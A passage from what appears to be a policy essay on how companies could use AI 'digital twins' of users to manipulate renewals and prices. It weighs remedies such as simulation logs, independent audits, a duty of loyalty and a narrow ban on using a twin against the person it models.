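Even complete records might not show that the message changed her decision. If a tested message raises renewals from 30% to 33%, as in the earlier illustration, 30 of every 33 users who renew would have done so anyway. The chance that the message caused any one of these renewals is 3 in 33, or about 9%. A court that awards compensation only if the message more likely than not caused the renewal would reject all of these users' claims, even though the company gained 30,000 renewals from a million users.

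Regulators are better placed because the EU and UK rules, like the FTC's, depend on a practice's likely effects. Regulators need a reason to investigate, but they can demand internal documents, and a company's experiments may show how many more people renewed after the tested message. Domínguez de Olazábal observes that complex assessments of unfairness have done little to stop deceptive design, even where it was already illegal. The duty to prove factual claims doesn't help when a service chooses a true statement because it will hurt the user.

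Investigators can use test accounts to catch a company that charges different people different prices. This works less well when the company uses digital twins, because an investigator would have to invent hundreds of people, each with consistent questionnaire answers and months of believable chats.

In the dating-app case, much of the evidence came from Anthropic, which supplied the AI model. Anthropic could see millions of messages across many accounts, whereas the deception and the payments weren't visible in any single conversation. Suppliers could sometimes detect steering in the same way, for instance if a client asked thousands of twins which remark would stop them from cancelling. But suppliers would have to read private simulations on a large scale, and they couldn't detect steering by a company that ran its own model.

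### Four possible remedies

The most direct answer to the problem of proof is a simulation log that records who queried a twin, for what purpose, which messages or prices they tried, what the twin predicted and what the company then showed the real person. Companies will have a weak case when they object to the volume, because the log needs only one result per message for each user, not every simulated reply. A stronger objection is that the log would list what works on each person, which a manipulator would want to steal. To reduce that risk, the company could delete the log after a fixed period and keep it away from its marketing staff. The log would also need some outside check, because the company could leave things out.

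An independent auditor could compare the log with what users received, check what the software was trying to maximise, and test whether the messages it chose did better with people who had recently been through a loss. Audits are expensive for small providers, though, and an auditor who depends on the company for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Disclosure rules for audits can also fail. New York City requires employers to publish bias audits of some automated hiring tools, but when Lucas Wright of Cornell University and colleagues checked 391 employers in 2024, they found only 18 published audits. The city largely lets employers decide whether the rule covers their tools.

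The legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have proposed a duty of loyalty that would require companies to act in the best interests of people who trust them with their data. The duty would cover the case that existing law handles worst, a true and legal offer that the service picked because the user was lonely. Lina Khan and David Pozen, criticizing a closely related proposal, argue that a company can't be loyal to its users while its managers owe loyalty to shareholders who profit from exploiting those users. Matchmaking adds another difficulty because the service would owe loyalty to two users at once. If Michael's twin suggests that he loses interest quickly, Michael would not want the service to tell Emma, though she would want to know. Courts could resolve such conflicts over time, as they have for lawyers and trustees, but for years providers wouldn't know what the duty required.

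A ban on using a twin against the person it models would be easier to understand, but "against" is vague. A discount found with a twin's help saves the user money even as it keeps her paying, and someone who wants to stop smoking may be glad of an app that can predict which messages will work on her. A narrower rule could name the decisions in which the company's interests plainly conflict with the person's. It would bar companies from using a person's twin to set her price or her pay, or to choose what she sees when she tries to cancel. It would also protect job applicants, whom consumer law leaves out.

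Such a ban would cost some people money, including the customer who can afford a dating service only at €12 a month. Companies could also get around it by testing on the twins of a few hundred similar people, or by using an ordinary statistical model instead of a twin. To prevent this, the rule would have to cover any prediction about the individual, but it would then also cover student discounts and loyalty offers that few people object to. Even so, the narrow ban, backed by a log, seems the best place to start, because a regulator could enforce it without proving what anyone was thinking.
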